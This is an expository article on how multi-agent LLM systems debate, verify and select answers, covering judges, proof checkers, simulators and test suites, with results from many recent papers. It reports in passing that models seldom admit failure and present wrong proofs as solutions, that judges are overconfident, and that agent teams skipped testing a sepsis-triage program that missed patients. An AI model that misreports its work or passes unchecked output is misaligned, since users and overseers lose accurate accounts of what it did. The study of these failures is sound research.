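The experiments also support having agents answer independently first. In the default set-up, agents spoke in turn, so later agents had already read earlier answers. Having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' answers raised performance by up to 3.3%. A second method, which also limited what agents could read from each other between drafts, raised it by up to 7.4%. On StrategyQA, adding agents tended to raise accuracy, while adding rounds before the vote tended to lower it slightly.

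### Diversity lost through communication

If agents from different companies find different solutions, reading each other's work might make those solutions alike. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) call the resulting loss the "interaction tax" in their paper *The Interaction Tax*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles into a square, where a program scores every solution. In their version of debate, two agents propose solutions and exchange critiques, and a third model merges the results.

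The next table shows how much each method changed the score compared with generating solutions separately, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Separate proposals, then merging | +0.012 | +0.016 |

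The first three methods helped copies of one model and hurt mixed teams. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a mixed team's separate solutions set a higher baseline. Each condition had only five runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Debate lowered the scores, but the evidence that lost diversity was the cause is weaker. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 afterwards, but their detailed results show that the drop came from merging, which did no harm on average. In debate the distance was 0.312, almost the same as without any interaction.

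Merging by itself had an estimated effect of −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to +0.094. That interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss, so these results don't show whether merging helps or hurts on these tasks. The merging model could see each proposal's score, and it mostly selected a proposal instead of combining several. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. On circle packing it improved on the best proposal in 60% of runs, while on a problem about sets of numbers it made the result worse in 50%.

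Critique worked when a mistake was easy to find. In one task, agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Teams of different models that debated produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for copies of one model. In another task, agents had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. The mixed teams produced a valid solution in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for the copies. An agent can check a total weight with one sum, but it has to search many combinations to find three evenly spaced numbers.

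### Debate among stronger models

Tests with stronger models have given debate little advantage so far. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tested a team of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. A single vote, which used three model calls per question, scored 94.4% on MMLU and 99.0% on school mathematics. A five-round debate, which used 15 calls per question, scored 93.8% and 99.0%. The vote left few errors to correct, so the test shows that debate wastes model calls on easy questions but provides little evidence about hard ones.

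*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested debate on tasks with more room for improvement. On questions about legal contracts, a single GPT-5 mini agent scored 83.4%, while the best of several three-agent debates scored 80.6%. The gap was similar with the older Qwen2.5, at 72.8% for a single agent and 71.0% for the best debate. On StrategyQA, debate and a single agent scored about the same.

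Debate rarely beat a simpler method in these tests, as with small models, but none of the tests used the newest models on questions hard enough for a vote to fail often. Those questions would be the best test, because a stronger model should be better at recognizing a correct argument from a minority. Morandi's results give one reason for caution. A Claude Opus 4.6 judge scored how closely the agents agreed after each round, but on MMLU its scores couldn't be used to tell agreement on a right answer from agreement on a wrong one. The system was supposed to stop debating once the scores were informative enough, but it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of the questions.

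## Checking by a separate model

Agents in a debate check each other's work while defending their own answers. A system can instead give each candidate answer to a verifier, a separate model whose only job is to accept or reject it. How much a user can trust an accepted answer depends on both the verifier's accuracy and how often the agents are right.

### The value of an accepted answer

A verifier accepts a share t of correct candidates and a share f of wrong ones, where f is its false acceptance rate. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 10% are correct. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 accepts 90 of the 100 correct candidates and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 25% of the 360 accepted candidates are correct.

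In general, if a candidate is correct with probability p, the accuracy of accepted candidates is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a fraction p of candidates are correct, and a verifier accepts a fraction t of the correct ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). This is higher than p only if t is greater than pt + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to t > f. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct candidates and 95% of wrong ones therefore doesn't increase the fraction that are correct.

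The odds are the number of correct candidates for each wrong one. The check multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 3 in this example.

| Accuracy before checking | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but hard tasks produce many more wrong candidates that it could let through. A developer who tries out a verifier on easy tasks will therefore overestimate how well it works.

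Reducing false acceptances usually helps more than accepting more correct candidates. When 10% of candidates are correct, raising t from 0.9 to 1 would increase the accuracy of accepted candidates only from 25% to 27%, while halving f would increase it to 40%. Checking also requires extra attempts, because the system needs a new candidate after each rejection. In the example, the verifier accepts 36% of candidates, so the agents need 2.8 attempts on average to get one accepted.

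A single accuracy figure for a judge can be misleading. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts grade more than 5,000 proofs that models had written for competition problems. They then tested models as judges on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of them correctly. GPT-4.1 judged 61.4% correctly, which is lower than the 64% a judge would score by rejecting every proof.

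If GPT-5 errs equally often on right and wrong proofs, about 82% of the proofs it accepts in such a set are correct. On problems so hard that only 5% of proofs are correct, about 31% of the proofs it accepts would be correct.

### When the second check repeats the first

Two checks raise accuracy from 10% to 50% only if the second verifier's mistakes are independent of the first verifier's. In the example, 270 wrong candidates pass the first check. In the next table, the second verifier always accepts 90% of the remaining correct candidates, but the number of the 270 wrong ones it accepts varies.

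| Share of the 270 wrong candidates that also pass the second check | Accuracy after both checks |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 23% |

At 90% the second check adds nothing, and above that it does harm, because it still discards some correct candidates. Even very different verifiers are unlikely to be fully independent, because the wrong candidates that pass the first check tend to be more convincing. A second verifier will probably accept a larger share of these than it would of wrong candidates in general.

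Asking the same model again adds very little accuracy. When Dekoninck and colleagues took a majority vote among five verdicts from GPT-5, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the verdicts' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached 99%. Errors in the human grades explain part of the shortfall. The researchers estimate that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have scored only about 95%. For GPT-4.1, a vote among five verdicts was slightly less accurate than a single verdict.

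### What an independent verifier needs

Ideally, a verifier is a different model from the author, has its own evidence, and sees neither the author's reasoning nor other verifiers' verdicts. Research supports some of these conditions better than others.

**A different model.** Four of the judges in the proof study had also written some of the proofs.

| Judge | Accuracy on all proofs | Accuracy on its own proofs |
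|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 81.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.4% |

The first three models judged their own proofs less accurately than any other model's. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize their own mistakes. Each model's figure for its own proofs is based on only a few dozen proofs and doesn't show whether it was too lenient or too strict. Still, using a different model as the judge is an easy precaution.

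*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, uses a judge that wrote none of the proposals. The judge isn't told which model wrote them, and it reads each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. If a verdict changes with the order, the benchmark reports it separately and leaves it out of the main results.

Even a verifier from a different company is only partly independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A verifier that shares the author model's mistake will probably accept it.

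**Separate evidence.** Dekoninck and colleagues gave some judges the official solution along with the proof. The judges' accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This may be because a proof should already contain everything a judge needs to check it.

The evidence for a factual claim lies outside the text, so if a cited page is wrong, a verifier has to run its own search to find the mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents working in sequence, in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

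**Hiding the author's reasoning.** Seeing fluent reasoning can make a verifier more willing to accept any candidate, correct or not. Suppose this raises t from 0.9 to 0.95 but doubles f from 0.3 to 0.6. On the hard task, the accuracy of accepted candidates falls from 25% to 15%, even though the verifier accepts more of the correct ones. Ko and colleagues' results on longer arguments make this a realistic worry.

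But a verifier sometimes has to check the reasoning as well as the answer. On contest problems with numerical answers, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered o3's score by almost 30%, so checking only the answer would have passed many bad proofs. The models also rarely warned the verifier that they had failed. In more than 1,700 wrong solutions, they stated only 114 times that they couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those statements.

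A sensible compromise is to have the verifier work out short answers itself before it sees the candidate answer. For a proof or a report, the verifier has to read the argument, but the system can first remove the author's statements of confidence.

The experiments on debate showed that models often adopt the answer of a unanimous group, and a judge that knows the vote count may do the same. Hiding the count from the judge is easy and loses no information, because the system can still combine the count with the judge's verdict afterwards.

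### Overconfident judges

Some systems ask the verifier how confident it is and send only the doubtful cases to a person. This works if stated confidence matches accuracy. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct response and one subtly wrong one. It grouped verdicts with similar confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

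The best judge, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time, with a gap of 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with a gap of 39 points, and many of its verdicts claimed a confidence of 90% or more. A rule that trusted such verdicts would have let many wrong answers through. Tian and colleagues then asked each model the same question ten times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. GPT-4o's gap grew to 47 points because it repeatedly gave the same wrong verdict.

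These models are all old, and the stronger judges had smaller gaps, so newer models may do better. A developer can test a judge by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on a few hundred cases with known answers. Tian and colleagues also propose giving several judges' verdicts and critiques to another model, which writes the final verdict. They report that this improves accuracy and calibration, but the final model has read the other verdicts, so its agreement with them isn't another independent check.

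### Scoring, ranking and resampling

When a system has several candidates, the verifier can compare them instead of judging each one alone. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four ways of choosing among eight proofs of the same problem. The same model, o4-mini, wrote and judged all the proofs.

- **Accept or reject:** the judge gives a verdict on each proof, and the system returns any accepted one.
- **Score:** the judge rates each proof from 0 to 7, and the system returns one with the highest rating.
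- **Knockout:** the judge compares two proofs at a time, and the winner goes on to the next round. Eight proofs need seven comparisons.
- **Repeated pairings:** the judge compares each proof with several others. The system turns the results into ratings, much as in chess, and returns the proof with the highest one.

An unselected proof was correct 26% of the time. Judging proofs one at a time raised this to 36%, and ranking by repeated pairings raised it to 47%. On the full set of 134 problems, the gain from ranking was a little smaller, at 17 percentage points. The knockout scored about 3 points lower than repeated pairings but needed far fewer comparisons, so it is probably the better choice for many systems.

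The methods that judged each proof alone stopped improving after about five proofs, while the ranking methods were still improving at eight. A judge may give two proofs the same score but notice, when reading them together, that one skips a step the other has to prove. Comparing proofs worked even though o4-mini was judging its own, so a developer with only one model can still benefit.

Ranking always produces a winner, even when all eight proofs are wrong. A system that is allowed to answer "no solution found" therefore needs an accept-or-reject check on the winner.

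A scorer also occasionally gives a very high rating to a wrong answer, which best-of-N then returns. This becomes more likely with more candidates. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk without collecting new answers or scores. It repeatedly draws random samples from the existing candidates, picks the highest-scoring answer in each sample, and returns the answer picked most often.

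Suppose a system has 20 candidates, ten of them correct. The scorer gives its highest score to a wrong answer and its next ten highest scores to the correct ones, so best-of-20 returns the wrong answer. Now the system draws five candidates at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The overrated answer is missing from 77% of such samples (0.95⁵), and a correct answer wins nearly all of those, or about 76% of all samples. The samples have to be small because, with 20 draws each, the overrated answer would appear in 64% of them and win every time it appeared.

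This method beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and scorer. It needs final answers that a program can match, so, like voting, it doesn't work directly on essays. It also can't correct a scorer that consistently rates the same wrong answer highest, since that answer will win most of the samples too.

### Checking where solutions diverge

A judge that reads five complete solutions spends most of its effort on steps that nobody disputes. AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, checks only the points where solutions part ways:

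1. It splits each agent's solution into short steps.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree, treating steps with similar meanings as the same step. Solutions share a path until they differ.
3. At each fork, a judge reads the shared steps so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the best-supported branch.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and so on to a final answer. It can also keep more than one branch open, in case an early choice was wrong.

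In one example, most agents gave a wrong answer to a word problem about pizza. One branch mixed up the quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person, Kate, who wasn't in the problem. A judge can spot these mistakes more easily by comparing the steps side by side than by reading a complete solution.

Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, voting averaged 56.3%, a judge that read the complete solutions averaged 55.8%, and AgentAuditor averaged 59.5%. The next table separates cases where the majority was right from cases where only a minority was right. AMC is a set of competition problems, and "solve again" means that a model worked out its own solution.

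| Method | School mathematics, majority right | School mathematics, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reads complete solutions | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| Solve again | 77% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

On school mathematics, AgentAuditor lost 2.7% of the correct majorities and recovered 65% of the correct minorities, so it beats a vote as long as correct majorities are less than 24 times as common as correct minorities. The ordinary judge lost 10% and recovered 7%, so on this test it would do worse than a vote in any team whose majority is usually right. The AMC percentages are much less certain because, judging by their values, they are probably based on only about a dozen problems of each kind.

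AgentAuditor was also cheaper than the ordinary judge, at about 970 tokens per question compared with 1,760, because it didn't have to read everything.

Some of the gain in this comparison may come from how AgentAuditor's judge was trained rather than from checking only the forks. The researchers trained the judge on forks with known answers, including cases where the popular branch was wrong, because they expected an ordinary judge to favour the majority. The judge's input includes which agents support each branch, so it would be useful to test whether removing that information works as well as the training.

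The agents were also small, older models, and the gains were smaller with better models. On school mathematics, AgentAuditor scored 3.3 to 4.1 points higher than voting with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already scored about 93%.

### Checks that teams leave out

Many teams of agents fail because their work isn't properly checked. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200 runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. Verification problems made up 21.3% of the failures, split fairly evenly among stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

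Those systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, but newer agents have the same problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to newer agents that investigate technical faults, and verification problems made up 23.5% of their failures. The most common of the three verification problems was an incorrect check, in which an agent approved a wrong output. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) developed a separate list of failures for each system, but found MAST was still a strong baseline.

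Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone wouldn't fix these failures, because many come from how a team divides its work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for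 two weaker models.

The teams' programs were cheaper to run, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost. But the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did. Each programmer worked on one module, and none was responsible for the whole. Social psychologists call this **diffusion of responsibility**, where people are less likely to act when others could act instead.

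Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. They tried each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of the six combinations reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Making one programmer responsible without the specification raised it by 26 points, and the specification alone raised it by 15.

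On average, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for ordinary teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether a run had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This is consistent with missing checks causing most of the gap, but doesn't prove it. A model labelled these behaviours after being told how each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

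In a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Missing checks consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The combined remedy worked best here too, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models tested were Claude models, so others may respond differently.

A team that writes a program or report in parts should check the assembled product, because a reviewer can approve every part and still miss a failure of the whole. One agent should be responsible for that check and able to fix the problems it finds.

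### Judging research proposals

All of this assumes that the verifier can tell good candidates from bad ones, and for some work current models barely can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores clearly differed and the researchers were highly confident.

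Human researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within two standard errors of chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten points, so the test is too small to rank the models, but it shows a gap between the best model and the researchers.

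Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. If those pairs are among the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Eighteen pairs are very few, but an aggregator usually has to choose between answers to the same question, so this weakness should be tested on more pairs.

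A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the comparison was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model, which used few tokens and had no web search. More time might improve the judgements of both. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also found that models have trouble choosing between research directions. The 14 models it tested chose correctly about 51% of the time on both kinds of research question. They averaged 58% on one kind of engineering question and 36% on the other, so the research questions weren't always harder.

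With a judge this weak, generating more proposals does little to help a system find the best one. The system would do better to use the judge to remove proposals with plain factual or logical errors, and let a person choose among the rest.

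## Selection by tests, proof checkers and other oracles

An oracle checks each candidate separately, so one correct candidate is enough, however large the wrong majority, if the oracle accepts it and rejects the others. The short program that found the one correct list of primes among five would also find it among 400 wrong ones.

Drawing more samples can't replace the verdict of a test, proof checker or other oracle. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* proves this for a simple kind of task. Suppose a model proposes answers A and B equally often, whichever is right. A selector that sees only the proposals can't distinguish the two cases, so it does no better than chance, however many samples the model draws.

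### Coverage with a perfect oracle

If an oracle accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one, final accuracy equals coverage, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k independent attempts with success rate p. With a success rate of 5%, fourteen attempts solve the task about half the time, and fifty attempts solve it 92% of the time.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw N samples for each task, count the m correct ones, and work out how often a random set of k of those samples would include at least one of them:

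1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

If two of ten samples are correct, a random set of five includes at least one correct sample 78% of the time. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives only 67%, and this shortcut underestimates the probability on average.

*Large Language Monkeys* showed in 2024 that a model could solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. It tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source software, each with tests for the fix. A single attempt passed the tests on 15.9% of the problems, and at least one of 250 attempts passed on 56%. The best system of the time scored 43% with one attempt. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per problem by DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the set for about $11, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

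Newer agents solve far more tasks on the first attempt and gain less from further attempts. *Inference-Time Amplification* reports results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%. Sixteen attempts raised coverage to 79.2%, or one more task.

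If every task had a success rate of 67%, eight attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The paper explains the shortfall by splitting the chance that all k attempts fail into two parts:

B + R(k).

B is the share of tasks that the model has no chance of solving, which the paper calls blind spots. R(k) is the share that it could have solved but by chance didn't. Only R(k) shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The levelling-off near 79% suggests that most of the remaining tasks are blind spots or close to it, although sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish a task that the model never solves from one that it solves once in a thousand tries.

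### The ceiling set by false acceptance

Most oracles make mistakes. Suppose the success rate is still 5%, and a test suite passes every correct program but also 2% of the wrong ones. The system draws programs until one passes. Each attempt produces a correct program 5% of the time and a wrong program that passes 1.9% of the time (0.95 × 0.02), so the program the system returns is correct with probability 5 / 6.9, or 72%. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that some program passes, but it doesn't change the 72%, which comes from the previous section's formula for the accuracy of an accepted answer.

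| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect oracle | Correct, 2% false acceptance | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 72% | 28% | under 0.1% |

The ceiling is lower on harder tasks. With the same tests and a success rate of 1%, only 34% of the accepted programs would be correct.

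Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that each have an original group of tests and a much larger extended group. They collected at least 50 solutions per task from each model, and at least 200 on HumanEval, then ran the extended tests on the solutions that passed the original ones. One program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

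Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. For many of the weaker models, the passing solutions were less accurate than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so with those tests they could never match that accuracy, however many attempts they made.

Researchers can easily overlook this problem because it doesn't show up in the results when the same tests both select and score the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* used the same tests for both, so its 56% is the share of problems for which at least one program passed the tests. The share the model actually fixed may be lower.

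Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious, because the system can draw more samples. This is true if the oracle never accepts a wrong program. If it sometimes does, false rejections also lower the ceiling. In the example above, tests that rejected half of the correct programs would lower the ceiling from 72% to 57%, because more wrong programs would get a chance to pass before a correct one did.

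A wrong program can also cost more than a correct one is worth. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and returning nothing costs nothing. If a is the ceiling for a task, an accepted program is worth a − (1 − a)c on average, which is positive only if

a > c / (1 + c).

When c is 4, an attempt is worthwhile only if the ceiling is above 80%, so a system with a ceiling of 72% shouldn't make any. With the same c, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing were free.

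The best number of attempts is low because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half of its tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, and the tests pass 2% of wrong programs. After one attempt per task, 94% of the programs that pass are correct. If the system keeps trying until it has a passing program for every task, only 66% are correct, because the later passes come mostly from the hard tasks. If a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and no program scores 0, three attempts give the highest average score, and seventeen or more are worse than not trying at all.

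The models in these experiments are old and the tasks are short. Stroebl and colleagues also couldn't explain why false acceptances rose steeply with extra attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The formula for the ceiling applies to any model, but a developer would have to measure the rates again.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, so selection can reach coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Where a checker is available, a model judge adds little. *Inference-Time Amplification* reports a test on hard formal mathematics problems in which a single attempt solved 19.5%, a model judge choosing among several attempts reached 25.0%, and coverage was 32.3%. Running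 the checker on every attempt would have identified a correct proof for the full 32.3%.

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted to prove. For example, if someone defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, the checker will accept a valid proof that there are 26 primes below 100, because the definition wrongly counts 1 as a prime.

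Other mismatches are harder to see. In the proof language Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. A statement can also have assumptions that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is provable because there are no such primes.

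If an AI system produces a computer-checked proof of a famous open problem, mathematicians only have to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms to know that the proof is valid. This is much less work than reading thousands of lines of proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

The statement should be fixed before sampling begins. Suppose agents write both the statement and the proof, and 10% of their statements are accidentally trivial while the rest faithfully express the intended theorem. If they prove half of the trivial statements and 2% of the faithful ones, 5% of all attempts produce a checked proof of a trivial statement and 1.8% produce a checked proof of the intended theorem. Only about a quarter of the accepted proofs then prove the intended theorem, even though the checker has made no mistake.

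Requiring formal proofs can also reduce coverage, because a model may solve a problem in ordinary language but not in a formal one. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems from an undergraduate competition with ordinary proofs as the best formal-proof model did with formal ones. That gap may be much smaller with current models.

### Simulators

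A simulator runs a plan or a design in a model of the world. For a puzzle, it can reproduce every rule exactly, so it is as good as a proof checker. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, *Inference-Time Amplification* found that a check suited to the task recovered essentially all of the possible gain from extra attempts.

A simulator tests a bridge or a delivery route only under the conditions that someone programmed. A bridge can pass every simulated traffic load and still fail in a storm if the simulator leaves out wind. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because a system that tries thousands of designs and keeps the cheapest one that passes will tend to find designs that save money on things the simulator doesn't test.

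An oracle that checks finished work also may not help judge work in progress. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but finding out whether a half-filled grid still has a solution may require solving it. *Inference-Time Amplification* proves that for some tasks with an easy final check, deciding whether a single step is good is as hard as solving the hardest problems that have such a check.

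### Test suites

Tests show only whether a program gives the expected results on the inputs the test writers thought to try. In SWE-bench, most of these writers were developers testing their own fixes, and they had no reason to anticipate every other fix an agent might write.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. All the patches had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

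That 20% is a share of the accepted patches, not of the wrong ones, so it isn't the false acceptance rate. If each of the 30 agents submitted a patch for all 500 tasks, about 6,100 patches were wrong according to the stronger tests, and the original tests passed 36% of them. The example with a ceiling of 72% assumed a false acceptance rate of only 2%.

Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Such estimates depend partly on how strictly researchers interpret each task. In one task, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program by a method that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test tried only a text password. They would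 fail if the password were stored as a number. This is a real fault, but a programmer could fairly object that the request never mentioned numeric passwords.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues found weaknesses at about the same rate in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, although agents score much lower on that benchmark.

Tests also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* ran known correct solutions to 122 programming-contest problems through the official tests, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. Some problems allowed several right answers, but the test accepted only one. The paper also found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next.

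Flaky tests are especially dangerous with repeated sampling. If such a test passes a wrong program one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten wrong programs will pass. Developers can reduce this risk with little extra work by rerunning the tests several times on the program they intend to keep.

### Tests written by models

Most programming tasks outside benchmarks come without a full set of tests, so agents often write their own. Such a test shows only whether the program produces the result its author wrote into it. For example, an agent that treats 91 as prime will write a test that expects 26 primes below 100, which will reject the correct program. Having a different model write the tests helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

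Yu and colleagues also used models to write their tests, but with several safeguards:

1. A model writes new tests from the description of the problem, the official fix and the original tests.
2. It looks for tests that demand one particular solution, such as an exact error message, and loosens them.
3. It adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run yet.
4. It writes variations of the official fix that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variation is still correct.
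5. It adds tests to reject the wrong variations and loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

The fourth and fifth steps are useful because writing wrong programs on purpose shows which errors a test suite would miss. But the procedure starts from a fix known to be correct, which an agent working on a new task doesn't have. The vote on correctness can also be wrong, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes.

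An agent on a new task can still use part of the method by writing a few plausible but wrong programs and checking that they fail its tests. Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests, and they expect that model-written tests could make false acceptance worse.

### Choosing patches without the hidden tests

The study of GPT-5.4 nano compares a practical selector with a perfect one. The system had to choose one of eight patches for each task without seeing the benchmark's tests, which the researchers used only for scoring. *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes the selection in detail. Model judges read the problem and a patch, and voted on whether the patch would work. Other judges compared the remaining patches in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only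 if the same patch won both times. The system returned the patch with the most wins.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Votes on single patches only | 72.0% |
| Votes, then comparisons in pairs | 76.4% |
| Best of the eight patches (coverage) | 79.0% |

By these figures, the selector recovered 78% of the available gain, but the 67.0% comes from a separate run, not from the average of the eight patches. A chart in the earlier version shows 69.8% for the same model alone, which would lower the recovered share to 72%. Either share is far higher than most of the votes and judges in earlier sections achieved.

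The system failed on 118 of the 500 tasks. On 105 of these, none of the eight patches passed, so a perfect selector could have solved only the other 13. Galanti (2026), one of the researchers, concludes in *Agentic Systems as Boosting* that further gains have to come from a better or more varied source of patches. A stronger model is one such source. The earlier version lists single-attempt scores of 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, both above the 79.0% that perfect selection would have reached.

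The committee didn't clearly save money either. With three comparison votes per pair, it solved 76.2% of the tasks at $1.10 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking had a reported score of 76.4% at $1.05. These results come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough.

Judges selected better from the same patches when they could look at the rest of the project's code. For a pool of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, this access raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the available gain that selection recovered from 24% to 40%.

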